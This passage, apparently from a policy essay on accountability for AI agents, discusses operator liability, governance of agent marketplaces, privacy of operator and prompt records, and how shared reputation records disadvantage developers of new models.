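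Blame may also change once a defect becomes public. An operator can't be expected to know about a hidden defect, but one who keeps using the model for payments after a public warning does so knowingly. The regulators described in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) would hold the organisation that deploys an agent responsible, not the model's vendor, although practitioners there said it was hard to oversee every agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts ultimate responsibility on the wrapper, which should catch bad results before they reach the user. After a warning, a further failure could reasonably count against both the weights and the operator.

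Who makes these judgments depends on how the system is governed. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with common rules could run an appeals process. In an open environment, each client would have to combine the records itself, so one client might clear an operator whom another still bans.

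### Effects on privacy and on new models

A record for the operator is meant to link all of that operator's agents, but competitors could use it to work out how many agents a firm runs and which kinds of work it is moving into. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats such privacy interests as legitimate. In its design, sub-agents that share a parent agent's tool server inherit the link to the operator without a separate decision each time.

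The A-corp would hide its owner's name from clients in ordinary dealings, much as a shop can accept a credit card while the bank handles the holder's identity. But two clients could still compare company numbers and find that they had dealt with the same A-corp. A marketplace could prevent this by giving each client a different number for the same A-corp and keeping the list that connects them. That list would be worth stealing, and a new platform may protect it badly, as Moltbook did with its open database. Some operators may also stay away. A former president of Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that mandatory identification would be a challenge for blockchain companies, whose industry developed around anonymity.

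A separate record for the configuration can expose private prompts, because a competitor who knows most of a prompt can hash likely versions until one matches. A salt like the one in BAID's identifiers would prevent this but make whitewashing easier. The marketplace could instead compute the hash with a secret key held in a TEE, so that identical prompts produce the same hash but outsiders can't test their guesses. An operator who has to show that a complaint was the model's fault may still find it easiest to hand over the prompt.

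Sharing a record also shifts the difficulty of entering the market from new operators to developers of new models. A new operator who uses a well-known model starts with evidence from thousands of earlier jobs, while the developer of a new model starts with none. Suppose an established model has failed 30 times in 10,000 independent jobs. A cautious client can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.41%. Now suppose a new model has a true failure rate of 0.1% and has completed 500 jobs without a failure. The client can be equally confident only that its rate is below about 0.6%, so they choose the established model, even though it probably fails about three times as often.

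Evidence from agent markets is lacking, but small software publishers have had similar trouble with SmartScreen. If clients keep choosing the model with the longest record, more of them will also be exposed to the same defects. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments could require variety in how developers train models. A marketplace could start smaller by sending new models a share of low-value jobs and comparing them with established models on the same attested tests.
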